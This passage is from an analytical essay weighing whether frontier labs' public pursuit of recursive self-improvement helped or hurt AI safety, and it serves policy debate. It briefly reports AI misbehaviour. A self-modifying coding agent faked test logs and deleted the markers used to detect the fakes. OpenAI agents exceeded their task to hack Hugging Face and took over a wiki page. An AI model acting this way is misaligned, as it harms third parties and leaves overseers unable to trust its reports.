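# Did frontier AI labs help or hurt safety by openly pursuing recursive self-improvement?

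## What the labs announced, and what "helped or hurt" compares

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. For decades, mostly philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it. Between 2023 and 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) began to describe it as work in progress, and OpenAI gave dates for it. Some observers think this openness informed and warned the public, while others think it made a dangerous race look normal, attracted investment and made the outcome seem settled.

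People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they don't separate the decision to pursue RSI from the decision to tell people about it.

### The terms

People in the industry use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) both strictly and loosely. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. Fortune (2026) described it more loosely, as the use of AI models to build the next generation "with little human intervention". When the difference matters, people call the case with no human in the loop "full" RSI.

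*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a small working example of such a loop, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researcher Jeff Clune built with a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The researchers give a coding agent a standard test of programming skill. The agent reads its performance logs, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and takes the test again. Every version that still runs goes into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, and the agent may pick any archived version to modify next. After 80 generations, the score had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent also sometimes faked logs of tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes.

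That loop rewrote the program around a language model but did not change the model. Closing the loop at a frontier lab would mean automating all the work that goes into a new model, including choosing what to try. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

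An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in machine ability that RSI might cause. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. RSI might also fail to cause one. Favaro and Clark point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the last tenth alone, the whole would go only ten times faster. For an explosion, the last tenth would have to speed up too, and each round of improvement would have to make the next one easy enough to find.

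The executives often prefer the word "singularity". An explainer from the University of Sydney traces the definition to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fortune (2025) fairly called it "a vague term". It is a level of ability, and RSI is one way to reach it, so a company can announce that it is pursuing superintelligence while saying nothing about RSI. Both differ from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis defines in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

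OpenAI's term "automated AI researcher" means a system that can run AI research projects largely by itself, and its term "automated research intern" means one that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Nearly all of the labs' statements mention alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its developers intend, including when nobody is watching.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

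The sequence starts with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and that the world had to take the possibility of existential risk seriously. One reason they gave for building the technology anyway was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime.

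Six weeks later, on 5 July, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In it, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who then led the alignment work, proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run many copies of it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it align superintelligence. They gave themselves four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. This was already a plan for AI to do AI research, though only safety research. That restriction probably doesn't mean much in practice, since a system able to invent and test new alignment methods could presumably invent and test new training methods too.

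In January 2025 Altman dropped the restriction, or at least stopped mentioning it. He wrote in a blog post, quoted by TIME, that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, he called OpenAI above all "a superintelligence research company". He described researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged in the same sentence that this was different from a system rewriting its own code unaided.

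Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. They planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman made OpenAI's case for openness on X the same day, writing that the company might "totally fail" at this but that the public ought to know about the attempt because the possible effects were so large.

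In December 2025, OpenAI's alignment researchers started a blog. In the first post, *Hello World*, they described their job as researching how to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". They acknowledged in a footnote that the whole field might need to slow down as such systems get closer.

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. Unlike OpenAI's statements, it contains no target. Favaro and Clark wrote that RSI was "not inevitable" but could arrive before most institutions were ready, and they supported this with figures on how much of Anthropic's work its Claude models already did. They described three futures. In the first, progress stalls and the world absorbs the AI it already has. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the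 third, AI systems build their successors. They thought the first was unlikely and that we are probably heading into the second. They were least sure what would happen to alignment in the third.

Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave a milder forecast for March 2028: by then, "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research might come from AI systems working "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, compared the two versions and read the new one as a retreat from full autonomy, but left open whether the reasons were technical or social. I hesitate to call it a retreat from the goal, because OpenAI's post lists building an automated AI researcher first among the company's three aims.

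On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first of its two dated targets. It wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it now had its research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined this target itself and judged whether it had been met. By its own figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. The company also reported strong progress towards its second target, a researcher by March 2028, which it now describes as working under human supervision. It admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

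Pachocki (2026) published the essay *An Alien Mind* the same day. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but stressed that he was not saying that greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for the field to do collectively. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's companion post did not spell out the abbreviation, and joked that RSI was "their new AGI".

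### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers said less, and later. In January 2026 Hassabis said Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after their training ended. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) classed this as recursive self-improvement, though a model that learns on the job is some way from one that builds its successor. By May he was more direct, saying of RSI in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), "All the leading labs are quite focused on that." So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive. He also said he had chosen provocative words deliberately, to get governments and economists to prepare.

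In August DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called RSI a key part of the case for investing in AI, as The Next Web reported. Then on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, described RSI as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own and that he said people would keep oversight of it. This is roughly what Altman had called "larval" and Hassabis "soft". Those adjectives have since been dropped, so comparing the headlines of 2025 and 2026 suggests a bigger jump than the definitions support.

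Meta named superintelligence as a goal but gave no date for reaching it. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", though slowly. Most of the letter is about what people might do with a superintelligence of their own, and it sets no target for an automated researcher.

Elon Musk's xAI appears to have published no dated target for RSI either. Musk has said more than once that "we are in the Singularity", but this is a claim about the present and doesn't commit xAI to anything. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him describing his plan for the company to staff in terms of speed: "What matters is velocity and acceleration."

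The labs said different things about recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI announced a goal with a timetable. Anthropic issued a forecast and a warning about work it was itself speeding up. Google's leaders acknowledged in interviews that they were pursuing RSI, while Meta and xAI talked mainly about superintelligence or the singularity.

### Helped or hurt, compared with what?

Claiming that these statements helped or hurt safety means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the labs had acted differently. A lab can choose whether to pursue RSI and whether to talk about it publicly, so there are three alternatives to what happened.

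| | The lab speaks publicly | The lab keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab pursues RSI** | Open pursuit (what happened) | Secret pursuit |
| **The lab does not pursue RSI** | Open warning without pursuit | No pursuit |

The response to OpenAI's December 2025 blog post shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Naomi Bashkansky's *Announcing* (2025) introduced the new blog to readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that if building RSI was OpenAI's position, it was good to say so plainly, but he found it sad that this was the position. He had hoped that the safety team would first try to find out whether anyone could build RSI safely, and would argue strongly against building it if not.

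Habryka's two reactions are consistent. The post helped compared with doing the same work in secret, because outsiders learned what OpenAI was doing and could object, as Habryka promptly did. OpenAI staff agreed that the company should not build RSI if it could not do so safely, and added a reference to an earlier statement on the subject. Compared with not trying to build RSI, OpenAI's project adds danger, and on that view the company's candour makes up for only a little of it.

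The arithmetic is simple. Let $V$ stand for how safe the world ends up. Then

$$V_{\text{open}} - V_{\text{none}} = (V_{\text{open}} - V_{\text{secret}}) + (V_{\text{secret}} - V_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of speaking openly about the pursuit, given that it is happening, and the second is the effect of the pursuit itself. Suppose speaking adds 2 points of safety and pursuing removes 10 (both numbers are invented). Open pursuit is then 2 points safer than secret pursuit but 8 points less safe than no pursuit, so two people who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the labs "helped" if they compare open pursuit with different alternatives. OpenAI would dispute the 10-point loss. Its leaders argue that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against other AI, which might make the second bracket positive.

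Critics can also dispute the 2. If an announcement leads rivals to hurry or investors to fund more of this work, that harm belongs in the first bracket, because the announcement caused it. Openness could then be worse for safety than secrecy.

The labs probably could not have kept their plans completely secret, because they recruit in public and their staff change employers often. The realistic alternative was a vague statement like Meta's letter, and speaking plainly has a smaller benefit compared with that than with secrecy. A lab can also publish its evidence and worries without a target date, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so someone may welcome the labs' warnings and still think that publishing a timetable did harm.

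The effect of "no pursuit" depends on who refrains. If every frontier lab had left RSI alone, the danger from their work on it would be gone, but if only one had, the rest would have carried on. The labs' defenders usually have the second case in mind. Anthropic, for example, argued that a pause by one lab would change who is in front and accomplish "much less" than a coordinated one. Critics usually have the first case in mind. Both can be right, in which case the question is whether the labs' own conduct made a joint halt harder to reach. Pachocki's reason for pursuing RSI was that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind. Its rivals can each give the same reason, which gets stronger with every lab that acts on it.

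Open warning without pursuit looks like the best of the four boxes, since it provides the information without the hazard. But the warning may depend on doing the work. A safety researcher at OpenAI argued in reply to Habryka that the best way to learn whether any form of RSI would be safe is to study a particular path towards it, fix the problems that turn up, and publish the evidence if the fixes fail. The researcher conceded that this is riskier than settling the question beforehand, but thought it more tractable. However, Good and Vinge described the danger decades ago without building anything. They could not supply measurements from inside a frontier lab, and the case for warning while building depends largely on how much those measurements add.

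## The case that openness helped

### The labs' reasons for speaking

The leaders of the labs have mostly defended their openness on democratic grounds. Altman appealed to the public interest when he announced OpenAI's two targets, and OpenAI expanded on this argument in September 2026. It wrote that AGI would benefit everyone only under democratic control, and that this "can only happen through an informed public debate". It argued that publishing incidents and safeguards would not be enough, because people also needed to know how the most capable systems were driving research inside the labs. OpenAI wanted this disclosure to be compulsory for itself and its competitors.

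Outsiders are badly placed to see how far labs have automated AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, participants noted that labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Most people also find it hard to judge the models that labs do release. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compared the public to a bystander who sees one Bugatti go past at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. Both cars just look very fast to the bystander, but the driver of the second knows that 300 is close to a record.

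In early 2026, how seriously people took RSI depended a lot on where they worked. *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the subject drew chuckles and Skynet jokes in Washington and Westminster but turned the mood sombre in San Francisco. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) found a similar split in interviews with 25 AI researchers. People inside the labs discussed RSI all the way up to the chief executive, while researchers elsewhere talked about it less and doubted it more.

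Anthropic had a further reason to publish. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, which would require labs in several countries to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A trigger would be hard to negotiate without figures on how far the automation has already gone. They also wrote that people outside the AI companies should take part in deciding what to do.

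Pachocki recalled that in mid-2023, after the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale, he and a colleague spent the night at the office wondering how to alert people to what was coming. OpenAI had already warned about superintelligence in general terms that May. His account shows that the wish to warn was sincere, but outsiders did not see the evidence that had convinced him until OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year later.

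Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and often criticises OpenAI, thought *An Alien Mind* was probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab. He particularly welcomed Pachocki's statement that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he objected to the claim that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than its predecessor, and he wanted OpenAI to start acting as if it believed the essay.

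People were arguing about the value of such statements well before anyone announced a date for RSI. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond", in which the company promised to become more careful as its systems approached AGI. He imagined ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change and promising to do whatever environmentalists wanted once the threat became real. The worry is that the company would keep drilling in the meantime. Alexander concluded that the practical response was to thank OpenAI and try to hold it to its word.

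Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture took a harder line that October in their essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They criticized people in AI safety who privately wanted the race to AGI stopped but publicly backed milder policies, arguing that this made a stop harder to coordinate. By their standard, Pachocki's essay is a large improvement on silence. It does less to address Alexander's worry, since OpenAI is still building what Pachocki warned about.

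### A date that outsiders can check

It is easier to hold a company to its word when it has given a date. OpenAI had set September 2026 as the target for its AI research intern, so it had to report something when that month came.

*Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes Altman's original goal as an intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most of the computing in AI. When OpenAI declared the goal met, it used a definition that left out the hardware. OpenAI also judged the result itself, so it would have been surprising if it had reported failure.

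Publishing the date was still useful. The Decoder could notice that OpenAI had softened its March 2028 target only because both versions were public. The benefit would have been larger if OpenAI had also published a test, such as a fixed set of research tasks for an outside evaluator to run and score. It could still publish one for the 2028 target.

A lab can also make checkable predictions without announcing a goal, which seems to offer much of the benefit of a dated target. Favaro and Clark used a benchmark from METR, an independent evaluator, which times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours two years later. That length had recently been doubling every four months. If the trend held, they wrote, tasks that take a person days could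 come within reach during 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. METR runs the benchmark, so Anthropic cannot quietly adjust the definition. The forecast also does not commit Anthropic to making it come true.

### What the labs measured

Published data can also help outsiders infer things the lab did not mention. Willison saw a steep climb from late July 2026 in OpenAI's chart of how much computing its researchers' coding agents used, and guessed that this was when staff first got the model later released as Astra. If he was right, he learned from the chart roughly when OpenAI began using its next model internally, which is the kind of information that participants in CSET's workshop worried about outsiders lacking.

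Anthropic's most quoted numbers concern code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The top of the same post uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, which can't be quite equivalent, because output had already started climbing in 2025.) Favaro and Clark called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI, which Anthropic suspected was also somewhat too high.

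To improve itself without people, an AI must decide what to try next as well as write code, so Anthropic's data on judgement are more informative than data on coding speed. Its staff reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, they found a moment when the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea.

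On 129 moments where the human had gone wrong, the judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the human's next move 51% of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The increase is more informative than either percentage, because choosing moments where the human went wrong favors the models. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

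The two results can be combined. Suppose researchers go astray in a share $p$ of their decisions, and take both percentages at face value. The model then has the better idea in a share

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

of all decisions, which passes one half only when $p$ is above about 0.68. Claude would have to be working with people who took a wrong turn at two out of every three decisions before its suggestions were usually the better ones. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 20%, though it put that number in a footnote and gave the 64% a bar chart.

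By September Anthropic had a broader measure. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic said this meant Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

OpenAI's headline figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, as of mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, summed over all the agents running at once, including helpers that other agents start. The figure measures running time, so an agent that makes no progress for three hours adds as much to the total as one that spends three hours fixing a bug.

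OpenAI's other data put the figure in context. People still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. An AI classifier decided which tasks counted as successes, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which gave researchers more opportunity to run them.

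Perhaps the most useful disclosure, which few people noticed, was OpenAI's data on how computing power shifted after it restricted research on Astra. OpenAI imposed the restriction on 7 August, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to look careful. The finding is useful to anyone designing a slowdown because it suggests that restricting one model mostly moves the work to others.

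The clearest case of a measurement changing informed people's minds came in November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, welcomed the assessment but regretted Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz then collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The forecasters at the AI Futures Project updated their timelines, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics were unmoved. Because the evidence came from an outside evaluator with access to internal data, it supports a more demanding kind of openness than a lab's blog post about itself.

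### When one person's frankness frees others

Frank statements might also make it easier for other people to speak up. An engineer who thinks her employer's project could end in disaster may keep quiet because she believes few colleagues agree, and her colleagues may be silent for the same reason.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of situation in 1978 with what he called a threshold model. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will too. Let $F(r)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower. If $r_t$ people are speaking at one step, then at the next step

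$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the process stops once $F(r) = r$.

Suppose ten people will each speak only once a certain number of others have spoken, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten are speaking. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would speak, because one voice would not be enough for anyone else. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one. An observer counting voices would think the first group was in revolt and the second had a lone eccentric, although nine of the ten people are the same in both.

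A statement from a senior leader can restart a group that has stalled like this. If a chief scientist joins the group as an eleventh member and speaks up alongside the lone speaker, two people are speaking, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join them. The number speaking then rises from four to six, eight, ten and finally all eleven.

Something like this seems to have happened around the start of September 2026. Dean Ball published a post admitting that he had been holding back about the risks of AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who described himself as a former sceptic, responded that the people who had worried in 2022 about losing control of AI had been right and he had been wrong, though he still doubted that it would end in human extinction. Another commentator, who posts as QC, admitted to staying quiet partly to avoid causing needless panic.

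After Pachocki's essay came out on 6 September, people at OpenAI joined in. Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for RSI, wrote that it was hard to rely on every company to slow down voluntarily and that the industry urgently needed shared safety bars. A colleague who posts as "vie" said Pachocki's attitude had never been in short supply inside the company, but not enough of it had come through in public until then.

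Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support but did not resign. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that, by the end of the month, a group of AI pioneers and executives had warned that the world was not ready for an intelligence explosion.

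Vie's remark is the best evidence that the threshold model applies, since it describes a belief that many people held and few voiced. The order of events weakens the case for crediting the labs, because Ball, Lazar and QC all spoke before Pachocki did. Part of the wave also has a simpler explanation. That summer OpenAI's agents had gone far beyond their assigned task and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and QC cited the hack as the reason for a change of mind. An event like that gives everyone a new reason to speak at the same time, so nobody has to go first. Pachocki's essay probably mattered most to OpenAI's staff, who had the most to lose by speaking and could now point out that their chief scientist had said the same.

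Even so, many people stayed below their threshold for speaking publicly. In late November, Wright (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that more than two dozen people had talked anonymously to Axios about debates inside the two companies, some of them over whether to halt all new training. Signing a joint letter is easier because everyone acts together. About 1,337 people, including staff of all the major Western labs, signed one asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

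A cascade also spreads a claim without improving it. Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and Turing Post counted more than 115 million views. It complained that he hadn't explained how he reached the number or what would change it, so readers got the fear without the means to assess the risk. This seems right about the post, though perhaps a bit hard on Hubinger, who was reporting a belief rather than trying to prove it. The public learned that the head of alignment science at a leading lab thinks this, but couldn't learn from the post whether he is correct. The same goes for the rest of the wave, and ten people who speak up because others have don't amount to ten independent assessments.

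### The hope that AI will do the alignment work

OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher would also work on alignment. This is a defence of pursuing recursive self-improvement, whether or not labs are open about it. If the hope is sound, the project might produce a solution to the dangers it creates.

To support this, Pachocki wrote that the concrete advances in alignment so far were closely entangled with general progress in AI. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was essential to the early AI assistants. He added that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics if it focused on that, but it did not because RSI and automated alignment research felt more urgent.

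The best experimental support comes from Anthropic, which published it in April 2026. The researchers gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems that are smarter than they are. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

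$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With an invented floor of 60 and ceiling of 80, a method that scores 65 has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing their findings with each other and trying again. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents had roughly ten times as many hours, so the comparison is better evidence of what automation makes affordable than of who is the better researcher. The result is still impressive, because the agents designed every experiment themselves.

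However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which may be the more serious limitation. Agents with a score to aim at can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a system smarter than its makers will behave well when it believes no one is watching. Pachocki himself observed that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, which is a problem if alignment is hard to measure. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their agents might find ideas no human would have considered, but acknowledged that someone still had to check whether those ideas were sound.

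That checking may be getting harder. OpenAI mainly does it by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. OpenAI conceded in its companion post that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

Mowshowitz raised a different problem. He argued that a system that can do alignment research is technically very close to one that can carry out RSI, so a lab that builds the first has more or less built the second. He took Pachocki's remark about mathematics as an admission that labs can choose which abilities to develop. He would rather they made AI worse at RSI and better at mathematics, or preferably medicine, but he thought competition was pushing them to do the opposite. Pachocki's own example partly supports Mowshowitz, since the human-feedback method that made models better behaved also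 made them much easier to sell.

The argument for automated alignment therefore holds only if the safety work comes first and people can verify it. One experiment on a problem with a ready-made score is encouraging about speed but provides little evidence about either condition. Openness did help in one respect, since sceptics can cite the failed transfer only because Anthropic published it.

### What the labs left out

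Anthropic chose to publish that failure, and the labs also choose most of what else the public learns. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out on 4 September that, with only light federal regulation, companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their systems. Within days, just before OpenAI published its two posts on the importance of an informed public, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, Fortune reported.

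The numbers are also selective. Lines of code and hours of agent activity are easy to collect and go up. OpenAI soon reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *the work now within reach*, an essay on its business, to show how much more work customers might find worth doing. Governance researchers have proposed measures that are harder to turn into advertising, such as how often AI systems subvert human oversight, and recommended that both the companies and outside organisations track them.

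While the labs have told the public more about where they are going, they have disclosed less about what they have built. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to the Stanford figures in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (29 April 2026). *AI Isn't Just Improving* reports that 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and his colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their strongest research systems for internal use.

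Selective disclosure can still be better than none. The posts of June and September 2026 contained facts that no outsider had, including some that the labs might have preferred to leave out. But readers can't know which unflattering facts are missing. On 14 October, more than a month after OpenAI's posts, TIME covered a new report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were working towards self-improving AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the report as "a rare look" at that work. The headline may exaggerate, but it would have made little sense if the labs had already shown the work to the public.

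## The case that it hurt

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, many of the labs' critics joined in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company warns that people might lose control of such AI or that a few might use it to gain too much power. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort, and its newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatories six days later (*AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

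Constantin (2026) pointed out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that these signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, three Fields medallists and a co-founder of xAI. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned about superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

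The signatories ask people to "reject" what they call Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. They do not ask for a law or for anyone to stop working on RSI, which is presumably why Verdon could sign. The thousand signatures therefore do not show how many people oppose RSI.

Two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, signed and went further. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces", warning in public that AI could cause human extinction while in private being "pedal-to-the-metal on RSI" and boasting about it to prospective investors. Anthony Aguirre called on Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately and to push for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too. In Fortune's *As AI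 companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (September 2026), he had called fully autonomous AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

The second face Tegmark describes is less private than he suggests. One of the institute's exhibits was a private 2023 investor pitch, later leaked, that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". But much of the rest comes from Anthropic's blog and its share-offering documents. A week before the statement, Willison quoted a passage in which Anthropic described its "compute multipliers" (roughly, methods for getting more out of the same chips) as a competitive advantage. The company expected to find them faster and faster as it approached RSI.

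The charge is mostly hypocrisy, and critics could make it because Anthropic had published both the warning and the pitch. Anthropic could become consistent by ceasing to build, as Tegmark wants, or by ceasing to warn, which would leave outsiders knowing less.

The signatories single out Anthropic, even though OpenAI was the one that set dates. They say Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. Axios had written in May that Anthropic "built a brand on being the responsible frontier lab". If the critics are right about how norms change, that brand makes Anthropic's example more harmful than a careless company's would be.

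### Objections to "When AI builds itself"

Commenters on AI safety forums had already raised similar objections to Anthropic's June post. In it, Favaro and Clark wrote that a slowdown would probably be good but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. One commenter took this to mean that Anthropic did not know how to solve alignment and would race ahead anyway, and asked who these less cautious developers were. Another suggested xAI and the Chinese labs. The first commenter replied that a company racing to recursive self-improvement without having solved alignment is itself a bad actor, whatever its rivals do.

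Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. One commenter found it heartening that a lab would more or less invite someone to stop all the labs. Another wanted a commitment that did not depend on anyone else, such as giving investors the right to sue if Anthropic broke or changed its safety policy within five years.

These are mainly objections to building RSI. The case against *announcing* it also requires showing that the announcements did harm that the same work done quietly would not have done. Critics argue that announcements may convince rivals that they will fall behind if they wait, attract investors, persuade the public that nothing can be done, and make an aim once thought reckless seem respectable because a safety-minded company has adopted it.

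### How a reckless aim becomes respectable

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. A respected company weakens both beliefs when it breaks the norm in public but not when it does so in secret, so this is an objection to talking openly about pursuing recursive self-improvement as well as to pursuing it.

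An engineer might turn down work on RSI because she thinks her peers would consider it reckless. If a company she admires then announces that it is doing this work, she learns that people whose judgement she trusts do not follow the norm against it. She also has less disapproval to fear, because anyone who condemned her would have to condemn that company too, and probably friends of their own who work there. If she takes the job, the next engineer has two examples to point to. Granovetter's threshold model applies here as well as to speaking out, since some people will break a norm only once enough others have.

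The company's reputation matters because people learn something from what a careful company does. Suppose an observer gives probability $p$ to the idea that pursuing RSI is acceptable. A company would pursue it with probability $q_1$ if it were acceptable and $q_0$ if it were reckless. After seeing the company go ahead, the observer should believe that it is acceptable with probability

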